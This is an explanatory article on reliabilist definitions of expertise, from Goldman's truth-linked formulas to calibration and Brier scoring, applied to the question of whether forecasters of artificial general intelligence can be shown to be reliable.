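# Reliabilist definitions of expertise and whether AI forecasters can be shown to be reliable

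## Reliability, expertise and the people who forecast AI

Reliabilism is a family of views in epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief. It holds that whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge depends on whether the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the position its best-known form in 1979. He later applied the same concern with truth to expertise, defining an expert in a domain, roughly, as someone who holds many true beliefs about it and few false ones.

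The reliabilist account, on which experts are people who are mostly right, is easiest to apply when the facts are already known. Anyone can check a botanist's identifications against the specimens. Identifying experts on the future is harder, because forecasters make claims about events that have not happened. The problem is acute for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. No forecast of the year AGI will arrive has yet proved right or wrong, and published forecasts differ by decades.

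### Process, truth-ratio and justified belief

Process reliabilism holds that a belief is justified when the process that produced it has a high truth-ratio, meaning that a large share of the beliefs it produces are true. Suppose Jones looks attentively into her back yard, sees a blue jay and comes to believe that one is there. Attentive looking has a high truth-ratio, so on this view her belief is justified.

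The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* continues its example. If there is a blue jay in the yard, there is at least one animal in the yard, and Jones has excellent grounds for thinking so. But suppose she believes it only because a notorious liar told her. Her belief is true but not justified, because justification depends on how she actually formed the belief, and taking a liar's word is a bad way of arriving at truths.

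Goldman did not say exactly how high the truth-ratio must be, because he thought the ordinary notion of justification was vague too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it need not reach 1.0 but must be well above 0.5. Goldman wanted to explain justification without using "good reasons" or "solid evidence", since those phrases would need the same explanation. He used only the notions of truth, belief and causation, so whether a person's method is reliable becomes a question of fact, regardless of what she or her admirers think.

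Forecasting is mostly inference from other beliefs. For a belief reached by inference to be justified, Goldman required that its inputs be justified and that the process be conditionally reliable, meaning that it yields mostly true beliefs when its inputs are true. Someone who extends a trend line can therefore fail by starting from bad data or by extending good data in a way that does not usually work.

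"Tends to yield" can also be read in two ways. Reliability may be a frequency, the share of the beliefs a process has actually produced that are true, or a propensity, which also covers what the process would produce in other possible circumstances. For eyesight, the two readings rarely differ in practice. For a method of predicting when unprecedented events will happen, there may be no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. The method may still have a propensity to yield true beliefs, but nobody would have observed it doing so.

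### Judging practices, and two senses of "expert"

From 1987 Goldman extended his work from individual minds to social practices, arguing for a veritistic, or truth-oriented, approach that rates a practice by the true and false beliefs that result from it. His book *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) applies this approach to subjects including testimony, science, law and democracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* (2001) gives the example of trials, where a procedure can be judged by how often it leads to accurate verdicts, compared with a rival procedure. Surveys of scientists, betting markets and newspapers' habit of calling famous researchers are practices in the same sense. Each leaves the public with beliefs about AI, and on Goldman's approach it would be judged by how many of those beliefs turn out true.

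The approach also explains why Goldman separated two senses of the word "expert". A reputational expert is widely believed to be an expert, while an objective expert actually has the true beliefs and ability that the title implies. The two often coincide, since reputations usually have some basis, but neither guarantees the other. For example, an unknown person may be better than a celebrated scientist at predicting when something will be invented.

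In botany, checking people's claims can narrow the gap between reputation and objective expertise. Many people have a reputation for expertise on AGI, but their objective expertise is in dispute. So it is worth asking what the members of each group that forecasts AI did to be included.

### Who forecasts AI, and what got them the job

Researchers qualify as experts by publishing. AI Impacts, which has surveyed them since 2016, released its fourth round in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Publishing a paper on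 machine learning is much stronger evidence that someone understands present systems than that they can say when future ones will arrive.

Superforecasters qualify through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. This comes much closer to Goldman's objective sense, though their record is on other questions, usually about politics and economics over short periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, in which superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but 300 days is short compared with the decades that some AI questions cover.

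In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity, which it revisits in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy et al., 2025) attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. With that much disagreement, picking a panellist at random is a poor way to find someone reliable.

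Users of forecasting platforms don't have to qualify. Metaculus combines the probabilities its users submit and scores them afterwards, while Manifold runs a market. The hope is that individual errors cancel out and that scores or winnings reward accuracy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked. It credits these platforms with a good record on well-specified, short-term questions, but warns that their users may share a particular outlook on technology and that traders have little reason to tie up money for decades. Some users are now AI systems. On 5 September 2026 one of them won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth.

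Other forecasts come from explicit models. Compute models estimate how much processing power it would take to train a human-level system and when developers will be able to afford it. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which based its estimates partly on the brain's computing capacity and gave a median arrival date of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues note that later analyses with updated trends give dates nearer 2030.

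Trend models instead extrapolate from a series of measurements. The AI Futures Project, which published the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the model's original version used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks and measures the length of the tasks they can complete by the time a human would need. Those measurements helped to estimate the date of an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Readers can inspect the assumptions of such a model, which they cannot do with a survey answer, but this does not show that its forecasts tend to be true.

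Finally, heads of AI companies, researchers with blogs, and investors make forecasts as individuals. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, compiled a list of people who had published at least two precise AGI forecasts with confidence intervals, and remarked that most of the conventionally famous figures in AI do not make specific predictions. Some public statements also have aims besides accuracy. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Goldman's definition is about what people believe, and statements with a second purpose are an imperfect guide to their beliefs.

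### When the questions resolve

Some forecasts about AI can be scored within a year or two. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, as measured by METR, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of that year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. Before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Questions like this quickly give forecasters a track record, but only on benchmarks.

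Other forecasts take decades to check. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters think a major harmful event driven by AI is more likely than not by 2050. Such a question can resolve as "yes" on any day before the deadline, but as "no" only once the deadline passes. An early count of resolved questions would therefore include the disasters that had happened but leave out those that never would.

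A third difficulty is wording that leaves the outcome open to dispute. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the following twelve months, and he grades them a year later. The last of his nine predictions in October 2026 was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it is the only one of the nine without a definition, so it is unclear what anyone could grade it against. Benaich is otherwise willing to mark himself down. Of his ten predictions from the year before, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

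LEAP handles the same problem with a vote. Its AGI question includes a detailed definition, but it resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists. This gives a clear answer but somewhat weakens the objective sense of expertise, since the people whose reliability is in doubt also decide which answer counts as correct.

Some forecasts can never be scored. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if something else happens first, so it cannot be scored if the condition fails. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that prediction markets have to refund the bets when this happens. Human extinction is the most extreme case, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened. When AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer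 was 10%.

### Forecasts of arrival in 2026

The table gives six forecasts of advanced AI that appeared in 2026, from the earliest date to the latest.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to arrive | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
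| Benaich (Lee) | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis (Tom's Guide) | October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus users (Sarma and colleagues) | Early 2026 | A system that meets the platform's own test | About 2033 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024, published September 2026 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
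| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | A commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

Much of the spread comes from the different targets in the third column. The same researchers who gave 2042 as the date when machines would be better at every task gave 2098 for the automation of every occupation. Definitions also differ in how anyone could tell that they had been met. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test", described in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), in which a system is trained only on what people knew by 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The AI Futures Project's target depends on which of two research teams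 a company would prefer, a choice that companies may never face.

The years in the table also measure different things. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. That implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and even odds in the late 2050s. This is rough, since the two medians may not describe the same panellist. The researchers' 2042 is already the year of even odds, so the gap between the two surveys is wider than it appears in the table.

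The earliest date in the table comes from one of the newest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, then discarded every run of their model that did not match this figure. The remaining runs gave a median of February 2027 for the automated researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

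Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the same model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was wrong, and they say that they published quickly and may have made errors. Their new forecast relies heavily on one report, and the factor of 1.7 is an estimate. It is hard to say how reliable a method is when its own users had to revise it so sharply. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, and if it happened, nobody could score the forecast.

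Some of the disagreement is about evidence rather than definitions. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses evidence about present systems to dispute the fast forecasts. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolations imply. He says this gap grew between June and October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and concluded that most forecasters, himself included, had expected too little progress. Both claims can be true, since a forecaster may underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how soon the consequences will follow. The phrase "expert on AI progress" does not specify which of these an expert has to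 be right about.

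## Defining an expert by true and false beliefs

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a person who knows little about a subject can decide which of two disagreeing specialists to believe. To answer this, he first had to say what makes someone an expert. He considered only cognitive experts, whose strength is knowledge, and set aside violinists and billiards players, whose strength is a skill.

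### The definition of 2001

Goldman first defined experts in a domain as people who have more true beliefs about it than most people do, or fewer false ones, or both. He thought "most people" was too weak and immediately suggested "the vast majority" instead. He let a high degree of belief count as a belief, which suits forecasters because they usually state probabilities. The definition does not depend on the expert's reputation.

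Comparing a person's beliefs with other people's is not enough to define an expert. Goldman imagined a domain in which nearly everyone holds many false beliefs. Jones avoids a few of the common errors, so he does better than almost everyone, but he is still not an expert. Goldman therefore added that an expert must possess "a substantial body of truths" in the domain, though he admitted that the size of this body is very vague. This requirement matters for the future of AI, where a person might do better than most of the public and still know very little.

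An expert must also be able to use these truths to answer new questions correctly. Goldman's expert knows which of her information to use and how to reason from it, or which outside data to consult. Expertise therefore consists partly of the true beliefs a person already has and partly of a tendency to form more, and forecasters' expertise consists almost entirely of this tendency.

Under Goldman's full 2001 definition, an expert has an extensive fund of true beliefs about a domain, and skills or methods for applying that fund successfully to new questions. He calls the fund "knowledge", but only in the weak sense of true belief. The definition does not require the expert to have good reasons for her beliefs, and much of the later criticism concerns that omission.

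### Knowing the arguments and being right

Goldman also separated two kinds of question within a domain. Primary questions are those that people study the subject to answer. Secondary questions concern the existing evidence and arguments on the primary questions, and what prominent researchers make of them. An expert in the strong sense has unusually extensive true beliefs on both kinds, while an expert in the weak sense needs them only on the secondary questions. Goldman introduced the weak sense as a concession to people who would call someone an expert for thoroughly mastering the evidence and the rival views, even if that person's own conclusions were largely wrong.

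Suppose Anna has read everything on whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe this century. She can reconstruct every argument, knows which researchers accept it and why, and reports the surveys accurately. She is confident there will be a catastrophe, but the century ends without one. Anna is an expert in the weak sense. Whether she is also an expert in the strong sense depends on which other questions count as primary. If they include how quickly AI systems improve and which safety methods work, she may have been right about most of the primary questions, and one error, even a large one, would not make her largely wrong. If the only primary question is whether the catastrophe happens, she is not an expert in the strong sense.

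Ben has read the same material and is confident that no catastrophe will happen. He passes the test that Anna fails, but until the century ends nobody can tell them apart by their command of the arguments. Carl has read nothing and has always assumed that there would be no catastrophe. He is also right about the outcome, but he knows nothing about the secondary questions, so he is not an expert in either sense.

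The philosopher Thomas Grundmann thinks the weak sense is unnecessary. In *Experts*, he treats it as ordinary expertise about a narrower domain, the literature of a field. On this view, Anna is an expert on the debate about AI risk, and possibly not on AI risk. This seems clearer because it shows what she can be consulted for. The title "AI risk expert" covers both her descriptions of arguments, which anyone can check today by reading the papers they come from, and her prediction, which can't be checked that way.

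### The formulas of 2018

Goldman returned to the subject in *Expertise* (2018), where he started from what experts can do for other people. An expert, he proposed, has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, to solve problems in a domain that they could not solve alone. Taken by itself this is a low bar. The philosopher Michel Croce gives the example of a grandmother with a vague idea of how fish breathe, who can help a grandson who has no idea at all. But Goldman also wanted to know what in the expert's head gives her the capacity to help, and for domains of information he answered with truth-linked formulas:

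- **TL1:** a person is an expert about a domain if and only if she has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about it than most people have.
- **TL2:** she meets this comparative condition, and the number of true beliefs she has about the domain is also very substantial in absolute terms.
- **The purely absolute version:** she has enough true beliefs and avoids enough errors, however well other people do.

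TL2 deals with cases like that of Jones. An astronomer who has just discovered a distant planet may have three true beliefs about it, three more than almost anyone else. Goldman doubts that this makes her an expert on the planet, because three truths are too few. The purely absolute version comes from the opposite kind of case. Most native speakers of English know a great deal about English but not much more than other native speakers, and on this version they are all experts. Goldman did not choose between these versions once and for all, because he thought the criteria for "expert" vary with the context. There is a separate dispute over which standard suits a domain where everyone does badly.

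The comparative condition also needs a comparison class, and Goldman left the choice to the speaker. The best physician of the eighth century held many false medical beliefs, more than an average physician today, but he was plausibly an expert among the physicians of his time. The choice strongly affects who counts as an expert on AI, because a machine-learning researcher may easily know more than most of the public but no more than most other researchers.

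TL1 and TL2 count only the beliefs a person already has. They leave out one element of the 2001 definition, the ability to answer new questions. The 2018 account treats this ability as part of the capacity to help others, which the true beliefs are supposed to explain. This makes the formulas simpler, but it exposes them to some awkward cases.

### People with no false beliefs

A person with no beliefs about a subject has no false beliefs about it. The first-pass definition of 2001 let a person qualify as an expert by having more true beliefs *or* fewer false ones, so somebody who had never heard of AI could be an expert on it. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, makes the same point with a herbalist who suspends judgement about every conventional medical experiment. She has no false beliefs about a new cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it probably have several, but a sensible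 patient would not ask her about the drug.

TL1 blocks this by requiring more true beliefs *and* fewer false ones, but it then excludes real experts, because people who study a subject form many beliefs about it and get some of them wrong. Suppose a researcher has 900 true beliefs about AI and 100 false ones, while most people have 20 true and 5 false. She has twenty times as many false beliefs as they do, so she is not an expert under TL1. Goldman noticed this problem in his own example, where the astronomer's colleagues have no false beliefs about the planet because they have never heard of it. In a note to *Expertise*, he suggested that experts might need only a comparatively high ratio of true to false beliefs. The researcher would then qualify, because 90% of her beliefs about AI are true, compared with 80% of most people's.

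A high truth-ratio isn't enough to make someone an expert, since a person with only two beliefs, both true, scores 100%. A forecaster could come close to that by predicting every day that no company will announce AGI the next day. Grundmann therefore combines reliability with what Goldman had earlier called power, the ability to produce a large number of true beliefs. A person who reliably forms many beliefs about a domain is competent in it. Grundmann argues that the best truth-linked definition requires an expert to be more competent than the majority at the time and competent enough in absolute terms.

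The condition about false beliefs also excludes gullible people. Someone who believes every announcement by every AI company will pick up many truths that a more careful reader misses, along with many falsehoods, so counting only true beliefs would favour the gullible reader. This is a problem for Croce's own repair of TL1, which dropped the condition about false beliefs, though he later replaced true belief with understanding.

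### Counting beliefs

All these versions assume that someone can count a person's beliefs, but the same opinion can be divided into beliefs in different ways, which give different truth-ratios. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 and a forecaster had expected it in 2050. For each of the 24 years from 2027 to 2050, she has a belief about whether AGI will first arrive in that year. She is wrong about 2035 and 2050 and right about the other 22 years, a truth-ratio of 92%. She also has a belief, for each of those years, about whether AGI will have arrived by the end of it. Here she is wrong about 2035 through 2049 and right about the other 9 years, a truth-ratio of 38%.

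Goldman conceded that counting beliefs is a problem, but replied that one can often see, without an exact number, that one person has more true beliefs than another. This is fair when comparing a machine-learning researcher with a passer-by on how present systems work, but it helps much less with two forecasters who have each thought about the arrival of AGI and named different years. Eder and Brössel's *Experts*, a survey of the philosophical literature, raises a related difficulty about the absolute threshold, which is that nobody has said how much of all possible knowledge about physics is enough. Goldman also wanted the formula to cover only beliefs that are comparatively important for understanding the domain, but he knew of no easy way to define importance.

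### Lucky guesses and borrowed truths

Under a truth-linked definition, whether someone is an expert depends on what she believes and not on how she came to believe it. If a thousand people each pick a year at random between 2027 and 2076, and AGI arrives in one of those years, about twenty will have picked the right year. Those twenty have a true belief about when AGI arrives that nearly everyone else lacks. Goldman acknowledged that lucky guesswork might be a counterexample to a purely truth-linked definition.

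The usual defence of the 2001 definition is that it excludes lucky guessers, because one correct guess is not a substantial body of truths and a guesser has no method that will carry over to the next question. This defence works well in weather forecasting, where there is another question every day. It is weaker for AGI, which arrives only once, so a guesser's success can't be tested on a second arrival. She can be exposed only by looking at how she does on other questions or how she reached her answer. Her guess would be unjustified under process reliabilism, so TL1 and TL2 are less strict about guessing than Goldman's own theory of justification.

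Some people get their true beliefs from other people. Croce's example is Denny, a ski instructor who memorises the answers to 10,000 physiology questions so that his brother can cheat in an examination. Denny then has a very substantial number of true beliefs about physiology, far more than most people, but he has no idea how they fit together. In Grundmann's version, Max knows no mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers any question at once. Max can therefore answer new questions too, so adding that ability to the definition does not obviously exclude him, especially since Goldman allows experts to use outside sources.

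A person who looks up the current Metaculus forecast whenever someone asks her about AI is in Max's position. If the platform is reliable, so are her answers. Grundmann treats Max as a decisive counterexample to defining experts by true belief. The counterexample is decisive if the word "expert" is meant to pick out people who can do the work themselves. But someone who only wants a true answer would do well by asking Max, though better by asking Andrew.

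Croce's remedy is to define an expert as someone who understands the domain better than most people do. She can fit a belief into a wider body of beliefs, grasps many connections between them, and appreciates which ones matter. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, agrees that experts need deeper understanding, and adds that they must be able to form justified beliefs without relying entirely on another expert's word. Grundmann objects that requiring understanding is too demanding. He counts the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as an expert who found correct solutions to difficult problems without having proofs and did not understand why the solutions were correct. Eder and Brössel reply that Ramanujan's insight looks like a prime example of the grasp that understanding needs.

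The choice of definition affects whether superforecasters count as experts on AI, since they may judge probabilities well without knowing much about how AI systems work. If expertise requires understanding the subject, many of them are not experts on AI, however accurate their forecasts. Under a truth-linked definition, their expertise depends on their accuracy.

### Evidence in place of truth

Goldman considered definitions that leave truth out. In *Expertise* he stated two:

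- **E1:** a person is an expert on a domain if and only if she has substantially more evidence about it, or better evidence, than most people in the relevant comparison class.
- **E2:** she has more or better evidence than most of that class, and she also regularly sets her degrees of belief by her total evidence.

Under truth-linked definitions, nobody may know who the experts were until long after they are dead. Either alternative would avoid this problem, and both exclude the lucky guesser, who has no more evidence than anyone else. Goldman recognised that adding an evidence condition to the truth condition would also exclude the lucky guesser, but he preferred to use truth alone for two reasons, one stronger than the other.

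His better reason is that people consult experts to learn the true answers to their questions, which makes sense only if experts are reasonably likely to supply them. An adviser who had an enormous amount of evidence but was habitually wrong would be worse than useless. The philosopher Jamie Carlin Watson makes a similar case in *Expertise and Cognition*, though he goes on to criticise truth-based definitions. He argues that without a link to truth, expert testimony might carry no more authority than a casual suggestion, and climate sceptics could claim the same standing as climate scientists.

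The other reason is that defining expertise by evidence invites relativism. Many epistemologists think there are different systems of rules for weighing evidence, and that one system can count a belief as justified when another does not. Whether a person was an expert would then depend on the system. Goldman mentioned two possible replies. There may be only one correct system, a view known as the uniqueness thesis, or reasonable systems may agree often enough to leave plenty of clear cases. If either is right, relativism is not much of an objection to E1 or E2, and the case against them rests mainly on the argument about consultation.

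That argument does not require the people now called experts to deserve the title. Ferreira Filho, in *Outlines for a Metatheory of Expertise from the Veritistic Approach*, concludes that truth-linked definitions fail to describe the people whom society calls experts. He thinks they may still serve as an ideal for judging whether other theories are too tolerant of false beliefs. As an ideal, Goldman's definition could be correct even if nobody alive is an expert on when AGI will arrive.

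### Whether E1 would rescue AI forecasters

Under E1, we could already determine whether many AI forecasters are experts, because we can check whether somebody has more evidence than most people without waiting until 2050. Researchers who train language models have seen results that outsiders have not, and know which methods people have tried and abandoned. If the comparison class is the general public, most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey would probably qualify as experts on AI.

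Under E1, everyone in the dispute could count as an expert, so the word would no longer help a layperson choose between them. The AI Futures Project and the median LEAP expert both have much more evidence about AI than the public does. Their dates are more than twenty years apart, and their different targets probably don't explain the whole gap. E1 gives no way to tell whose evidence is leading them to the truth.

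E1 concerns evidence about a domain, and it is easy to switch domains from present AI systems to future ones without noticing. Someone who has seen ten times as many benchmark results as her neighbour knows much more about present systems. She has more evidence about the date of AGI only to the extent that benchmark results bear on that date, and Naam and the trend modellers disagree about how much they do.

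E2 is more demanding, because it excludes people who have the evidence and ignore it. But applying it requires some idea of what that evidence supports. Lifland and colleagues built their latest date around a single estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Another forecaster could accept the same estimate and move her own date by a few months. Both sides could claim to have based their beliefs on their total evidence. The threat of relativism is practical here, because they disagree about how much a single unusual report should count. Goldman replies that the clear cases are enough. E2 would still exclude someone who was certain that AGI would arrive next Tuesday, but most serious forecasters are not clear cases.

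Grundmann defends a stronger evidence-based definition, which he thinks handles Max as well. His expert has more evidence than the majority, more conditionally reliable skills for reasoning from it, and, as a result, sufficient competence in the domain. Max fails because he can't reason from mathematical evidence at all. But the last two conditions bring reliability back, since competence in Grundmann's sense includes it. Many of the researchers who answer surveys about AGI clearly meet the condition on evidence. Whether they meet the other two depends on how often their reasoning about the future of AI leads to true beliefs, a question they could have left open under E1.

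## Reliability when forecasts are probabilities

Goldman counted a high degree of belief as a belief, so his definitions cover a person who is 95% sure that an AI system will pass some test next year. If the system passes, she had a true belief. A person who says 30% is much harder to classify. She allowed for a pass, so she would not be exactly wrong if the system passed, nor exactly right if it failed. A credence of 30% is neither true nor false, so it cannot count towards a truth-ratio.

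A simple repair would be to count how often the claims are true, since "The system will pass" will turn out true or false even though a credence of 30% will not. The philosopher Weng Hong Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, considers this idea and finds it too crude. A person who gives 30% to a claim also gives 70% to its negation, and one of the two must be true. Exactly half of her credences would therefore count as correct, unless we counted only those above 50%. Even then, the method would treat credences of 51% and 99% alike. Suppose it rains in a city on 90% of days, and a forecaster who knows this gives rain a 51% chance every day. If it happens to rain every day for a month, all her claims are true, but 51% was a bad forecast each time.

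### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, describes how to check this for a weather forecaster. For each probability of rain she uses, we find the days on which her forecast was close to that value and calculate the share of them on which it rained. Plotting these shares against the probabilities gives her calibration curve, and she is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal.

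Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A scoring rule gives a number to each forecast separately, and the numbers can then be averaged. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the two most common rules are:

- **Brier score:** (p − o)²
- **Logarithmic score:** −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 30% has a Brier score of 0.49 and a logarithmic score of 1.20. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.09 and 0.36.

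The two rules differ most on rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to an AI-driven disaster next year, another gives 0.1%, and the disaster happens. Their Brier scores are 0.98 and almost 1.00, which are nearly the same even though the forecasts differed by a factor of ten. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who gave 0% would have an infinitely bad score.

Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score from stating the probability she believes. The most obvious rule, the distance between p and o, is not strictly proper. A forecaster whose credence is 70% expects an average distance of 0.42 if she says 70% but only 0.30 if she says 100%, so she does best by exaggerating. Jeffrey Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, points out that Goldman used this linear measure for how close a credence was to the truth.

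The average Brier score over N questions splits into three parts. First group the forecasts by stated probability. In each group, n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability and f is the share of the events that happened. F is the share that happened over all N questions. Then, adding up over the groups:

- **Calibration error** = Σ (n/N)(p − f)²
- **Discrimination** = Σ (n/N)(f − F)²
- **Uncertainty** = F(1 − F)
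- **Brier score** = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It is 0 if all or none of the events happen and reaches its maximum, 0.25, if half of them do. Someone who answers every question with the overall frequency F gets a Brier score equal to the uncertainty. This is one reason Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable without some adjustment for difficulty.

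The table compares four forecasters on the same ten events, seven of which happen. A gives every event 70%. B gives 95% to the seven that happen and 5% to the three that do not. C gives every event 50%. D gives 5% to the seven that happen and 95% to the three that do not. Uncertainty is 0.21 for all four.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
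| A: 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B: 95% for the seven, 5% for the three | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| C: 50% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| D: 5% for the seven, 95% for the three | 0.9025 | 0.21 | 0.9025 | 3.00 |

A is perfectly calibrated, and B is slightly off because the events to which B gave 95% all happened. But anyone who had to prepare for these events would rather ask B, since A's forecasts don't show which seven to expect. Calibration alone therefore cannot define expertise. Discrimination alone can't either, because the formula measures only how well a forecaster sorts the events, regardless of the probabilities she assigns to them. D sorts them as well as B does, but would mislead anyone who didn't know to reverse D's forecasts.

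### Calibration as the measure of reliability

Goldman considered replacing the truth-ratio with calibration in his 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. On that proposal, a person's credences are reliable if, for each number d, the share of true claims among those given credence d is about d. Dunn shows that the ordinary truth-ratio is a special case of this, because if full belief is a credence of 1, being well calibrated means that nearly everything the person believes is true.

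Goldman proposed calibration as a measure of reliability but rejected the idea almost immediately. A person who has opinions about many claims, 70% of which are true, can become perfectly calibrated by giving every claim a probability of 70%. Goldman thought it clearly wrong to call her perfectly reliable.

An obvious response is to measure reliability by accuracy instead, using the average Brier score. Dunn argues that this fails too, with an example about birds:

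1. The more reliable a process is, the better justified are the credences that come from it.
2. Suppose that a process is more reliable the lower its average Brier score.
3. When a birdwatcher sees a red patch in a tree, a cardinal is there 70% of the time (otherwise it may be berries), and she gives 70% to a cardinal. Her average Brier score is 0.21.
4. When she sees a blue patch, a blue jay is there 95% of the time, but she gives only 60% to a blue jay. Her average Brier score is 0.17.
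5. So her credence about blue jays is better justified than her credence about cardinals.

Dunn finds the conclusion absurd. A red patch makes 70% the best credence to have, while a blue patch supports a credence much higher than 60%. The blue-jay forecasts score better only because blue patches are better clues. Most of their score, 0.1225 of the 0.17, is calibration error, and the cardinal forecasts have none. Someone could keep the Brier score as the measure of reliability by giving up the first premise, which is a form of reliabilism. Dunn replies that this would refute reliabilism too easily, and that the measure is more likely to be wrong. He thinks the mistake comes from full belief, where gathering truths and being calibrated go together. Credences can do better on one and worse on the other, and he identifies reliability with calibration.

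His definition starts with all the claims to which a process gives a credence, both actually and in nearby situations that could easily have arisen, grouped by credence. For each group, he takes the squared gap between the credence and the share of its claims that are true. He then averages these squared gaps, weighting each group by its size.

The nearby situations are there to exclude luck. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered visitor of the day and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor, so everything she has learned from him is true, but asking him is not a reliable method because she could easily have arrived one place earlier in the queue.

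The same step gives Dunn an answer to Goldman. If it is only by chance that 70% of the person's claims are true, the share will be different in nearby situations, and her constant 70% will be badly calibrated there. But if the share is stable, Dunn accepts that she is perfectly reliable. He even accepts this of someone who gives 50% to every claim and to its negation, who is bound to be calibrated because exactly half of those claims are true. He compares this second person to a man who sees a tiger running at him and believes only that there either is or isn't one, which is a useless belief but not an unreliable one.

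So Dunn needs something else to explain why A is a poor adviser. He compares two ways of diagnosing a broken finger. The first gives every swollen finger a 70% chance of being broken. The second also takes pain into account, and gives 90% when the pain is severe and 50% when it is mild. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a break, including 45 of the 50 in severe pain and 25 of the 50 in mild pain. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, but any doctor would choose the second, which has a Brier score of 0.17, against 0.21 for the first. Dunn says the second method has more of another virtue, which he measures by refinement, the uncertainty minus the discrimination. He suggests that refinement captures something like what Goldman called power.

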